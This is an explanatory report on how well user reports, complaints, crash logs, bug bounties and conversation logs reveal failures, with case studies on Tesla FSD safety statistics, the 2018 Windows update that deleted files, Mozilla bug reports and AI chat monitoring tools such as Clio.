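The behavior of trained drivers is poor evidence of how owners will behave. Tesla used its cabin cameras to check where drivers looked before 28,307 lane changes in its European test cars. Before moving right, drivers made at least one relevant check 91.8% of the time with FSD on and 81.4% of the time when driving by hand. Tesla calls this strong evidence against complacency. But these drivers were at work, in company cars with cameras on them, and the volunteers in Google's commuter trial had also promised to pay attention. Tesla says it gave regulators similar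 results for untrained drivers on demonstration drives. Those results would be more relevant, though such drives are too short for drivers to get bored.

### Where owners switch the system on

Owners drive enough miles for collision rates to be measured precisely. But they decide when and where to use the system, so its miles may be easier than the ones they drive by hand. Tesla's figures by road type show part of this selection effect. In the table, "by hand" means manual driving in North American Teslas with modern safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

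| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of miles by hand | Major collisions per million, FSD | Major collisions per million, by hand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | −45% |
| Arterial (main road) | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | −69% |
| Urban collector (busy town street) | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | −61% |

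FSD miles are more often highway miles, where collisions are rare whoever drives. To remove this advantage, one can take FSD's rate on each road type and weight it by the mix of roads that people drive by hand:

0.457 × 0.118 + 0.100 × 0.144 + 0.330 × 0.383 + 0.113 × 0.597 ≈ 0.26

With the same mix of roads, FSD would have about 0.26 major collisions per million miles, 48% below the rate for manual driving instead of 61%. Differences in road type account for about a fifth of the original gap.

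Owners can also choose to use FSD on the easier miles within a road type. Suppose that town streets consist of easy miles, with 0.25 major collisions per million miles, and hard miles, with 1.5 per million, and that FSD changes neither rate. If 10% of FSD miles are hard, the FSD rate is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.375. If 40% of manually driven miles are hard, the manual rate is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.75. FSD would appear to halve the collision rate, as it does in Tesla's data, even though it prevented no collisions.

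That example assumes strong selection, with hard miles six times as dangerous as easy ones and four times as common in manual driving. Actual selection may be too weak to explain the whole gap, but nobody can tell from the published data. Tesla could not control for traffic, weather or the difficulty of the situation, and it describes its comparisons as "observational associations" rather than estimates of cause and effect. That description is fair, and more cautious than the headline claims on the same dashboard.

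The cars differ as well. Tesla also compares FSD with its oldest cars, which lack modern safety features, because it says they best represent the average vehicle on the road. These cars had 1.18 major collisions per million miles, nearly six times FSD's rate. But modern Teslas driven by hand had only 0.51, so more than two-thirds of the difference exists even without FSD.

In its study of lane changes, Tesla dealt with this problem by using only cars with its latest hardware whose owners had enabled FSD. On highways, FSD had one minor collision per 20 million lane changes, compared with one per 200,000 by hand. This hundredfold difference is suspiciously large, since FSD only halves the rate of minor collisions on highways overall. Using identical cars doesn't control for why these owners changed lanes by hand when they could have left it to the car. They may have been in a hurry, or the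 gap may have been tight.

Comparing FSD with its own earlier record avoids some of these difficulties. On busy town streets, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, from 0.67 to 0.38 per million miles, while the rate for manual driving hardly changed. The fall is too large to be chance. Better software is a plausible reason, since Tesla released a major new version at the end of 2024. But that version also attracted more use on town streets, so the owners and their routes may have changed too. On highways, FSD's rate rose by 17%, which could easily be chance because the 2024 rate is based on only 29 collisions.

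### The criticism of Tesla's safety claims

In the United States, Tesla made bolder claims than it did to European regulators. Its finance chief said in July 2025 that a car on FSD was ten times safer. Reuters examined the claim in a May 2026 investigation, which Carrier Management (2026) republished. Of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters, ten said it amounted to misleading marketing.

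The largest error was that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag had deployed, but counted other drivers' crashes if a vehicle was towed away, which happens after many milder crashes. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation using only airbag crashes for both groups. Teslas using driver assistance then went about three times as far between crashes as the average car, instead of ten times. Benedetti warned that this did not mean they were three times safer, because the comparison still had other flaws.

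One of these flaws was the difference in vehicle age. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, and nearly all manufacturers have added safety features such as blind-spot monitoring between those model years. Another flaw was that Tesla included miles driven with Autopilot, its simpler system for highways. In November 2025 Tesla removed those miles and reduced its claim to seven times safer, but it kept the mismatched crash definitions.

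The dashboard for Europe avoids the airbag error because it compares Teslas with Teslas and uses one definition of a major collision for owners with and without FSD. But it keeps another rule that Reuters criticised, which attributes a collision to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that happen within 30 seconds of a driver-assistance system switching off. If an owner takes over from FSD in a dangerous situation and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

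On busy town streets, Tesla counted 162 major collisions with FSD. The rate would match that for hand driving only if there had been another 159 in which the system switched off between five and 30 seconds beforehand. That seems unlikely, but Tesla could settle the question by publishing the number of such crashes.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal took up the criticism in a letter to NHTSA, which Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June. They added that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the company's count may miss some of the worst crashes. This is a serious problem for estimating the true number of crashes, but it matters less for a comparison between Teslas, because cars driven by hand can lose their equipment in the same way.

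The senators also asked NHTSA to make companies disclose their mileage, number of vehicles, road type, operating conditions and the method behind any public safety claim. NHTSA describes its crash reports as an early warning of defects rather than a basis for comparing companies. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions about its safety statistics. NHTSA, which has several open defect investigations into Tesla's systems, referred the questions to the consumer-protection agency, which declined to comment.

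Reuters also interviewed nine former Tesla workers who had labelled video from customers' cars to train the software. They described cars that failed to stop for school buses or pull over for emergency vehicles. Some clips showed owners taking over at the last second because the car had not recognised a pedestrian on a crossing. A team with special access, which colleagues called the "trauma team", reviewed near misses with pedestrians. Collision counts do not include events like these if the car hits nobody.

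Seven of the nine said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. Their accounts are good evidence that these failures occur in owners' cars, but not of how often they occur, because a labeller sees only the clips that managers assign and doesn't know how many uneventful miles lie between them.

### How the Dutch authority used both groups

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars, and the regulator checks them once they are on the road. In Europe an authority has to approve them first, so the Dutch authority, the RDW, needed evidence before any owner there could use FSD. It approved the system on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of examination.

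According to the RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the RDW compared test cars running FSD in Europe with the newest Tesla models driven without it. Using the newest models largely avoids the problem of comparing against old cars. But the RDW doesn't say who drove the comparison cars. If ordinary owners drove them, the comparison was partly between trained and untrained drivers.

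The RDW also checked how Tesla had collected its data, had its own experts review the statistics, and ran its own tests. It did more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. It drew on 1.8 million km (about 1.1 million miles) of driving with FSD in Europe, more than any distance Tesla gives. The RDW may have learned a good deal from the tests about how the car behaves in particular situations, but it couldn't have learned much about the rate of serious collisions, for the same reason that Tesla couldn't from its million miles.

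Owners soon provided more mileage. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system without "any relevant incidents", according to the RDW. The RDW also made Tesla report every month instead of every year.

Twenty-four million km is about 15 million miles. If "relevant incidents" includes every major collision, the upper bound on the Dutch owners' major collision rate is 0.2 per million miles, the same as the actual rate for North American owners. In about two months, the Dutch owners would have reduced the upper bound to a fifteenth of the bound for Tesla's trained drivers.

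The RDW does not define a relevant incident in its explanation. At the North American owners' rate, one would expect about three major collisions over that distance, with a 5% chance of none. At the rate for Europeans driving by hand, one would expect about four, with a 1.4% chance of none. Either the system is doing very well on Dutch roads, or the Dutch owners were lucky or unusually careful, or the RDW left out some collisions, perhaps because another driver caused them. A count of all collisions, with their causes, would distinguish between these explanations.

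The RDW's safety claims have become slightly weaker. When it announced the approval, the RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" and credited the strict monitoring of the driver. In June it called the system "at least as safe as" the others. Both statements compare FSD with other driver assistance, not with a person driving without any.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that no public evidence showed that the system improved safety or that it introduced no new risks. It also noted that US authorities were investigating the system. In another statement, ETSC cited a Reuters report of 15 June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. The RDW responds that it verified the manufacturer's data and did not rely on that data alone. It also says that it cannot always publish details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive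 information with it, so outsiders have to rely on its judgement of the unpublished evidence.

### The European vote

The Dutch approval is provisional, and the member states have yet to vote on extending it to the whole European Union. They did not vote at two earlier meetings of the responsible committee, and according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), the European Commission moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December 2026. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the population.

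Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that on 4 December the French transport minister said France would vote yes. France had been one of the strongest critics. Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened its monitoring of drivers and cut the maximum *speed offset*, a setting that lets the car exceed the posted limit, from 50% to 10%. Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch approval, and a rejection would invalidate all of these national decisions.

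Sweden's main objection was to the speed setting. Claims Journal reports that, in a letter of 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. A 10% offset does not meet that demand as written. Estonia shared the concern about speeding but allowed the system because the driver remains responsible.

Tesla's evidence on speed came from its trained drivers. Tesla took 708 random samples in which the car was exceeding the speed limit it had detected, and discarded 28 at low speeds. In 98% of the rest, the car was no faster than the typical vehicle around it. But every sample had to include at least one other vehicle going the same way, so the study can't show what the car does on an empty street outside a school. Tesla also examined cases in which the software itself had raised the maximum speed, whereas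 Sweden objected to a setting the owner chooses.

In June, the Finnish authority Traficom (2026) took a positive overall view of the system. It accepted that the car often makes safer decisions than a person and reacts faster in many situations. Its doubts were mostly about the driver. To take over, an owner whose hands are off the wheel must take hold of it, perhaps while it is turning, and this may be hardest on a slippery road at high speed. Traficom also asked how the car would overtake on winding, hilly roads, where its cameras cannot see far ahead.

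Tesla's own drivers have tested in Finland for several years, covering 40,064 miles with FSD. That is enough to learn how the software handles snow but far too little to measure a collision rate. The testing also doesn't show whether an owner with no special training could correct a skid in time. A regulator could test this directly, without endangering other road users, by putting ordinary drivers on an icy track and making the system fail.

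The system may change again before the vote. Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reported on 2 December that the Commission had confirmed that approval would require further safety changes. France has also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads and respond quickly to French drivers' feedback. Owners who start using it there will therefore supply evidence about a different version from the one Tesla's trained drivers tested in 2025.

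### Waymo's order of testing

Trained operators supervised Waymo's cars at first. The paying riders who came later do not supervise, so their alertness does not affect the taxi's safety. Waymo's collision rate therefore measures the automated service without a driver's help, whereas Tesla's measures the software and the owner together.

Riders also can't switch the system off before a difficult junction, which would leave that junction out of the record. Some selection remains because Waymo chooses the cities and streets it serves, so it compares its cars with human drivers in the same markets and adjusts for the types of road and neighbourhood, according to Carrier Management. It also compares crashes of the same severity, such as those in which an airbag deployed. Outside researchers have worked with Waymo on studies in peer-reviewed journals, while Tesla keeps the crash data behind its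 American claims secret.

Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than the average human driver over 127 million miles without a driver. A difference that large over that distance is unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare with, and David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. The 127 million miles are also too few to support a claim about deaths, since they are less than half of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

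Tesla moved closer to Waymo's order when it launched its own robotaxis in Austin in June 2025. Former employees told Reuters that staff spent months filming the streets of a small zone and labelling the video. The company also put safety monitors in the front passenger seats and had others watch remotely. Nearly a year later, it had only about 50 robotaxis in the city. Rides in Austin can show how the software performs on streets Tesla has prepared for in detail, but an owner may switch on FSD on a road that nobody at Tesla has looked at.

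## Bug reports, complaints and crash logs from users

Before a failure in everyday use can lead to a fix, the user has to notice and report it. Then someone at the company has to understand the report, rank it above other work, and *reproduce* the failure, which means making it happen again where an engineer can study it.

A large number of users can make up for losses at the first two steps, noticing a fault and reporting it. Suppose half of the people who encounter a fault notice it, and 1 in 20 of those report it. A fault that 400 people encounter then produces about 10 reports, and one that 40,000 people encounter produces about 1,000. Extra users help less with the later steps. If an engineer mistakes the fault in the first report for a known, harmless one, they will probably do the same with the other 999.

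### The Windows update that deleted files

Microsoft released its October 2018 Update for Windows 10 on 2 October and paused it about two days later because it had deleted some users' files. The company explained the cause in *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018). Windows lets people redirect standard folders, such as Documents, to another drive. After the previous update, some people who had done this complained about an empty duplicate folder, so Microsoft added code to remove the duplicates. Combined with another change, that code deleted the old folder even if it still contained files.

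Users who had redirected their Documents folder from drive C to drive D but left some old files on C lost those files. Some may not have known the files were there, because an early version of OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage program, could redirect folders without moving the files already in them.

Microsoft put the reports of actual data loss at "one one-hundredth of one percent" of installations, or 1 in 10,000. The true rate may have been higher, because the company published this figure a week after the release and some people might not open an old folder for months.

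The first two steps had worked. Members of Windows Insider, a programme for volunteers who try new versions early, had reported deleted files up to three months before the release, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Has A Software Quality Problem*. Most of their reports had only 3 to 10 upvotes from other testers in Feedback Hub, the app that collects them, and were mixed in with thousands of other comments, such as requests to make File Explorer look more modern. Fortune (2018) reported that nobody had flagged the problem because it seemed to affect only a few users.

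Upvotes roughly indicate how many people care about a problem, but they don't reliably indicate how severe it is. A problem that affects 1 in 10,000 people would harm only about 100 of a million testers, so its report would get about 100 votes from victims even if all of them found and upvoted it. In the office example, a deleted folder did 1,000 times as much harm as a frozen screen. On that scale, ten votes for a deleted folder should outrank 9,000 votes for a cosmetic complaint.

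Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped* gives another explanation for why Microsoft didn't act. Unnamed insiders said that engineers saw the reports but misunderstood them. For two years, a few testers every month had complained of deleted files when Windows had logged them into a temporary account and their files were safe in their usual one. Microsoft had added a message to explain this, and the engineers assumed that the new reports were about the same thing.

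Both explanations could be true, since a report with thousands of votes might have made an engineer look again. But if the insiders are right, a higher ranking alone might not have been enough. Both groups of testers described the same symptom without knowing the cause. A trained tester with a written procedure might have recorded which account was open and where the folders were, and those details would have distinguished the two problems.

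According to bit-tech's *Windows 10 October 2018 Update fixed, Microsoft claims*, the update also skipped the group of Insiders who usually test a version last. That was careless, but more testers might not have helped, because the engineers might have misread their reports too.

Microsoft responded by letting testers rate a problem's impact and severity, so that it could spot serious problems even when few people reported them. Windows Central describes the rating as a scale from one to ten and expects many testers to exaggerate. If everyone who complains chooses ten, the rating will no longer distinguish lost files from cosmetic flaws. Requiring an engineer to investigate every report of lost data would be harder to abuse, but it would take more work.

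Microsoft resumed the release more than a month after withdrawing it. *Resuming the rollout of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* reports no further evidence of data loss among Microsoft's Insiders and millions of other devices. If users who lost data would have noticed and complained, even one million installations without a reported loss would, by the rule of three, put the rate below 3 in a million, about a thirtieth of the original figure.

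### Reports from Mozilla's users

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lets anyone file a bug report in a public database. *User feedback in software evolution* (Ko and Chilana, 2010) analysed nearly 500,000 of these reports, covering 15 years. About 80% of the contributors were ordinary reporters, who described problems but never had the job of fixing one, and they filed 54% of the reports.

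Only 13% of the reports from ordinary reporters led directly to a fix. 42% were duplicates, and 38% were incomplete, invalid or about something that worked properly when a developer tried it. Mozilla declined to act on 3%, mostly requests for features that few people would use.

The 13% figure understates how perceptive the reporters were. Mozilla fixed the problem behind 73% of their duplicates but credited the fix to another report. Including those duplicates, about 44% of their reports (0.13 + 0.42 × 0.73) concerned something that Mozilla fixed. However, two-thirds of these duplicates arrived after someone had attached a patch (a proposed correction to the code), so they could show how many people had the problem but were too late to reveal it.

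Ko and Chilana also read samples of the rejected reports. A third of the incomplete, invalid and unreproducible ones described problems already fixed in a newer version. The other two-thirds came from unusual configurations on the reporter's computer. Some of these may have been real faults that the developers couldn't trigger, like the garbled printouts in the office example.

About 8,000 people, or 6% of Mozilla's ordinary reporters, filed half of the reports that led to fixes. They were most active before a release and had learned over several years to write useful reports. Ko and Chilana compare these volunteers to the testers in a company's closed beta.

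Many of the others expected Mozilla to diagnose their problems. One nursing student, who had already spent a long time isolating the cause of an error, asked, "Do you do your own x-rays before going to the doctor?" Ko and Chilana think a technical support service should have handled most of these people's problems before they reached a developer. A company with a good support desk might therefore get more out of its customers' reports than Mozilla did.

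### Crash logs

An automatic crash log saves the user from describing the problem. Microsoft's crash-reporting system, Windows Error Reporting, ran on about a billion computers by 2009, when Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues described it in *Debugging in the (Very) Large*.

When a program crashes or stops responding for five seconds, Windows builds a label from the program's name and version, the component that failed, and where in the code it failed. If the user agrees, Windows sends the label to Microsoft. Reports with the same label go into the same *bucket*, and ideally each bucket holds all the reports of one bug and no others. In more than 90% of cases, Microsoft already has enough information about the report's bucket, so the computer sends nothing else.

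Otherwise, the server requests an extract of the computer's memory from the moment of the crash. A program then uses about 500 rules to look for the code most likely to be responsible. It starts from the function that ran last and works backwards, ignoring functions known never to be the cause. Programmers can also compare thousands of crashes at once. In one case, 96% of the crashing computers had the same outside company's driver (a program that operates a piece of hardware), although the fault appeared to lie in Windows itself. The company then found the bug in its own code.

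Programmers rank the buckets by size and usually start with the largest. The team's motto was "data not decibels", meaning they should fix the bugs that affect the most people, not those that affect the people who complain loudest. Starting with the largest buckets is efficient because a few bugs cause a large share of the crashes. In an early version of Word 2010, fewer than 0.1% of the buckets contained a quarter of all reports, while the rarest quarter was spread over 92% of the buckets.

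Glerum and colleagues found that Microsoft was 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug from a crash log as one reported by a person. They point out that a log records what was happening inside the program, whereas a person can describe only the symptoms. Some of the gap is probably also because a crash is obviously a fault, while people also report things they merely dislike.

Crash logs can show how often a known fault occurs. In 2007 Microsoft began to receive crash reports from computers with a particular processor. The manufacturer had already found and documented the fault but did not know it could happen so often. It issued a fix, and within two days the number of reports fell to a fifth of its peak.

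But the number of reports can exceed the number of people affected. One computer infected with malicious software sent 27,000. The share of errors that users agreed to report also rose from 40–50% on Windows XP to 70–80% on its successor, Vista, so more reports did not necessarily mean worse software. Beta testers may also have unusual computers. During one Windows beta, nearly 5% of crash reports came from machines whose owners had made the processor run faster than its design speed, compared with about 1% after the release.

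Sorting mistakes make it harder to estimate how many bugs remain. In early versions of four Office programs, between 4% and 10% of reports were alone in their bucket. This share, f₁/n, is the Good-Turing estimate of how many future reports will reveal a new bug. But Glerum and colleagues assume that reports on their own are in the wrong bucket, because in their experience with very large samples, every real bug turns up more than once. If they are right, the Good-Turing estimate would be much too high here.

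Crash logs revealed over 5,000 bugs in beta versions of Vista, after programmers had found and fixed more than 100,000 with automatic code-checking tools. But crash logs would have been little help with the files deleted in 2018, because Windows was running as programmed when it deleted the folders and there was no crash to log.

### Outsiders who look for flaws

Security flaws can also go unnoticed, since a browser with a serious flaw may work normally until someone attacks it. Many companies therefore pay outsiders for each flaw they find. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of rewards at Chrome and Firefox.

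| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $580,000 | $570,000 |
| Rewards | 501 | 190 |
| Average cost per reward | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of the security flaws fixed that came from the programme | 28% | 24% |

The researchers estimated that one member of a browser security team would cost about $500 a day, Network Computing reports. Each company had therefore learned of about a quarter of its known flaws for roughly the price of one employee. Part of the saving comes from the hunters' unpaid work, because the companies pay nothing for a search that fails. Few hunters earned as much as they would in a full-time job, and the most common number of rewards per recipient was one.

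*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) reports significant differences between the types of flaw that outside hunters, internal teams and attackers find in the same two browsers. Hunters are therefore a useful addition to a trained team, but they spend some of their effort on flaws that attackers are unlikely to use. The study recommends rewarding hunters more for finding the kinds of flaw that attackers exploit, and for working on development versions, which most customers don't have yet.

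These programmes are cheap to run only while most reports are worth reading. Since 1 October 2026, Google's reward programme for open-source software, such as the programming language Go, has refused reports of product flaws. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company as saying that automated submissions had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were not valid. Google still accepts some of these reports through other programmes and has promised an update in early 2027.

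The extra reports could overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose each report takes an hour to check. If one in five is valid, finding a real flaw takes five hours on average. If AI tools bring in so many bad reports that only one in 50 is valid, it takes 50 hours, even though people are sending in as many real flaws as before.

Apple has the same problem as Google, according to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026). *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that large technology companies find it harder to identify the real flaws. Leong also says that AI has made flaws much easier to find. A company that rejected every AI-written report would therefore lose some good ones. Requiring a working demonstration of the flaw might be better, since it would shift the work of reproducing the flaw from the company to the sender.

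### Owners' complaints about red lights

In the United States, car owners can complain to NHTSA as well as to the manufacturer. NHTSA also receives crash reports from manufacturers under its Standing General Order, issued in 2021. It used these complaints and crash reports, together with media reports, when it opened an inquiry in October 2025 into traffic violations by FSD (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025).

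| Source | Reports | Reports of a crash | People injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 44 | 3 | 5 |
| Tesla's mandatory reports and the media | 14 | 11 | 18 |

Only 7% of the owners' complaints involved a crash, compared with 79% of the other reports. Owners told NHTSA about cars that ran a red light or turned into oncoming traffic without hitting anybody. Eighteen complaints concerned red lights, whereas Tesla's mandatory reports covered six crashes at red lights. With the mandatory reports alone, NHTSA would have had less evidence of how the car behaves when a driver or luck prevents a crash.

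Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with Maryland's state police and transport authority and concluded that the failure might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that intersection. A complaint that the car "sometimes" runs red lights, without saying where, would have been much harder to investigate.

By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints from owners, 14 reports from Tesla and 4 from the media, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Some of these 80 reports may describe the same incident, and they are probably a tiny fraction of all failures. The inquiry covers about 2.9 million cars, or about 46,000 for every owner complaint.

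Trained drivers recorded failures far more often, with 846 at traffic lights in about 14,200 miles on Tesla's European test circuits. North American owners drove 1.9 billion miles with FSD on in ten months of 2025. If their cars failed at traffic lights even a thousandth as often per mile, there would have been over 100,000 failures, compared with the 18 complaints about red lights. The comparison is crude because the software and roads were different, but a complaint count clearly can't provide a failure rate.

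NHTSA asked Tesla for information including the miles driven each month with FSD on and off, the number of complaints owners had sent directly to Tesla, and Tesla's opinion on whether an attentive driver could have intervened before each crash. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported in March 2026 that Tesla had received several extensions of the deadline.

### Crashes in glare and fog

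NHTSA is also investigating crashes in which sun glare, fog or dust impaired the car's cameras. FSD depends entirely on cameras to see the road, and is supposed to warn the driver when their view is too poor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it gave no warning until immediately before the impact. It had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA opened its inquiry into Tesla FSD collisions in reduced visibility in October 2024, with four crashes that Tesla had reported under the Standing General Order. By March 2026 it had nine, including one in which a pedestrian died. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists two from the manufacturer, seven from mandatory reports or the media, and none from owners' complaints.

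The fault is hard to notice, which may explain the lack of complaints. An owner can see a car run a red light, but can't easily tell that a warning should have appeared and didn't. If the road ahead is clear, the car may drive through the glare without any visible mistake. Trained testers could find such a fault before a crash by driving towards a low sun on a closed track, with a dummy car in the lane, and recording whether the warning appears.

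The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla didn't report it until 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the warning system. It later told NHTSA that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla also said that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Telemetry may therefore record a failure in full without anyone at the company recognising it, much as Microsoft's engineers misread their testers' reports.

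In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an *engineering analysis*, usually the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles and six further incidents. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically finishes such an analysis within 18 months, or by September 2027 in this case. NHTSA was also conducting a separate inquiry into how Tesla reports crashes.

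### What outsiders can learn from mandatory reports

NHTSA doesn't have to wait for owners to complain, because it requires manufacturers to report certain crashes. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, the requirement covers crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total, though Lambert acknowledges that Teslas probably also cover the most miles with driver assistance.

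NHTSA publishes the reports, but at Tesla's request it redacts the most informative parts of the company's reports as confidential business information. These include the description of what happened (redacted in 99.9% of cases), the software version, and whether Tesla meant the system to work on that road. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost none of their descriptions.

Without the software version, outsiders can't check whether crashes of a certain kind stopped after an update. Without the description, they often can't tell whether the Tesla hit another car or was hit by one. If they don't know whether the system was meant for that road, they can't separate a software failure from an owner's misuse. NHTSA has the full reports, so its investigators can look into these questions, but nobody outside the agency can check their conclusions.

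Some details remain public, including the city, month, time, road type and speed before the crash. Lambert matches them with local news and police accounts to identify fatal crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more in November. This method works best for deaths, because a local newspaper is unlikely to cover a crash that only broke someone's wrist. It also reveals little that the police or reporters didn't know, such as what the software detected.

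### Failures that go unreported

A failure can go unreported because nobody notices it, because it causes no damage, or because it harms someone who has no way to report it.

| Channel | Silent errors | Near misses | Harm to people who aren't users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' reports and complaints | Missed until the user sees the result | Reported if they are alarming enough | Depends on the user knowing and caring |
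| Automatic crash logs | Missed if the program keeps running | Missed unless the software records an error | Missed |
| Rewards for outside flaw-finders | Found if the company pays for that kind of flaw | Usually irrelevant, as hunters report the flaw itself | Often prevented, if hunters get there before attackers |
| Mandatory crash reports | Included only after a serious crash | Missed | Included if the crash is serious enough and the manufacturer learns of it |

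A company can automatically log some silent errors if it knows what to look for. Microsoft lets programmers add checks that send a report when something that should be impossible happens, even if the program keeps running. A check that compared the number of files before and after an update might have caught the 2018 deletions. But a programmer who had thought of that danger would probably have written the deletion code more carefully.

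Near misses are harder to define. A car might send video to its maker whenever the driver brakes hard, but that would miss a close pass the driver never noticed. Trained testers can record near misses on a planned route, as the Belgian testers did when the car tried to overtake cyclists.

Bystanders have the fewest ways to report a failure. NHTSA calls its complaint form a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire, and a cyclist who swerves to avoid a Tesla is unlikely to know the owner, the software version or whether the system was on. The driver may not have noticed the cyclist, and there was no collision to report. Unless the police or a passer-by with a camera takes an interest, probably only the cyclist's family and friends will hear about it.

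## User conversations and test sessions with AI models

A chatbot's developer depends less on reports because it usually has a record of the conversation. A user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain, but the developer can still find that answer in the log.

No staff could read millions of conversations a day, and people who tell a chatbot about a divorce or a debt may not want a stranger to read what they wrote. Some developers therefore have AI models read the conversations and show staff only summaries and totals.

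### How a model reads the logs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built an early system of this kind, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). It works in four steps:

1. The system draws a random sample of conversations.
2. A model answers set questions about each one, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
3. Software groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster that comes from too few people or conversations.
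4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes any that still reveal private information.

One run of Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. To test it, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

The system has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). That year Anthropic also let three outside research groups ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns them that the published accuracy figures cover only the topic of a conversation. Nobody had validated the system's judgements of how Claude behaved. If researchers ask what went wrong in each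 conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", the model will report a fault in every one.

Anthropic withheld every answer to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters. It acknowledges such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. It recommends using a classifier with fixed categories instead of clusters to estimate how common a behaviour is.

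### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier is usually another AI model, which compares each conversation with a written definition of the failure. The share it flags is rarely the true failure rate. If r is the true rate, s the share of real failures that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake, then

flagged share = s × r + f × (1 − r)

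r = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of failures and flags 0.15% of all conversations. If it never flags a harmless conversation, the true failure rate is about 0.17%. If it wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 harmless conversations, the true failure rate is about 0.06%, and two-thirds of the flagged conversations are false alarms.

People can estimate the false alarms by reading a few hundred flagged conversations. The missed failures are much harder to count. In the second case, someone would have to read about 18,000 unflagged conversations to find one.

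Human readers also disagree. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 of its models' responses to people in serious distress, and agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A classifier can't be much more accurate than the labels people use to check it.

### Distress and flattery in real conversations

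In the same publication, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warns that both estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

These figures show how many users may be in danger, not how often ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI estimates that recent changes reduced bad responses in such conversations by 65%, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. On more than 1,000 especially hard test conversations, the updated model's responses met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI chose conversations likely to cause failures, so the 9% failure rate is weak evidence of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

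In a given week, a group of 500 typical users would include, on average, fewer than one person who shows explicit signs of suicidal planning. A trained tester can play such a person but has to guess what that person would write.

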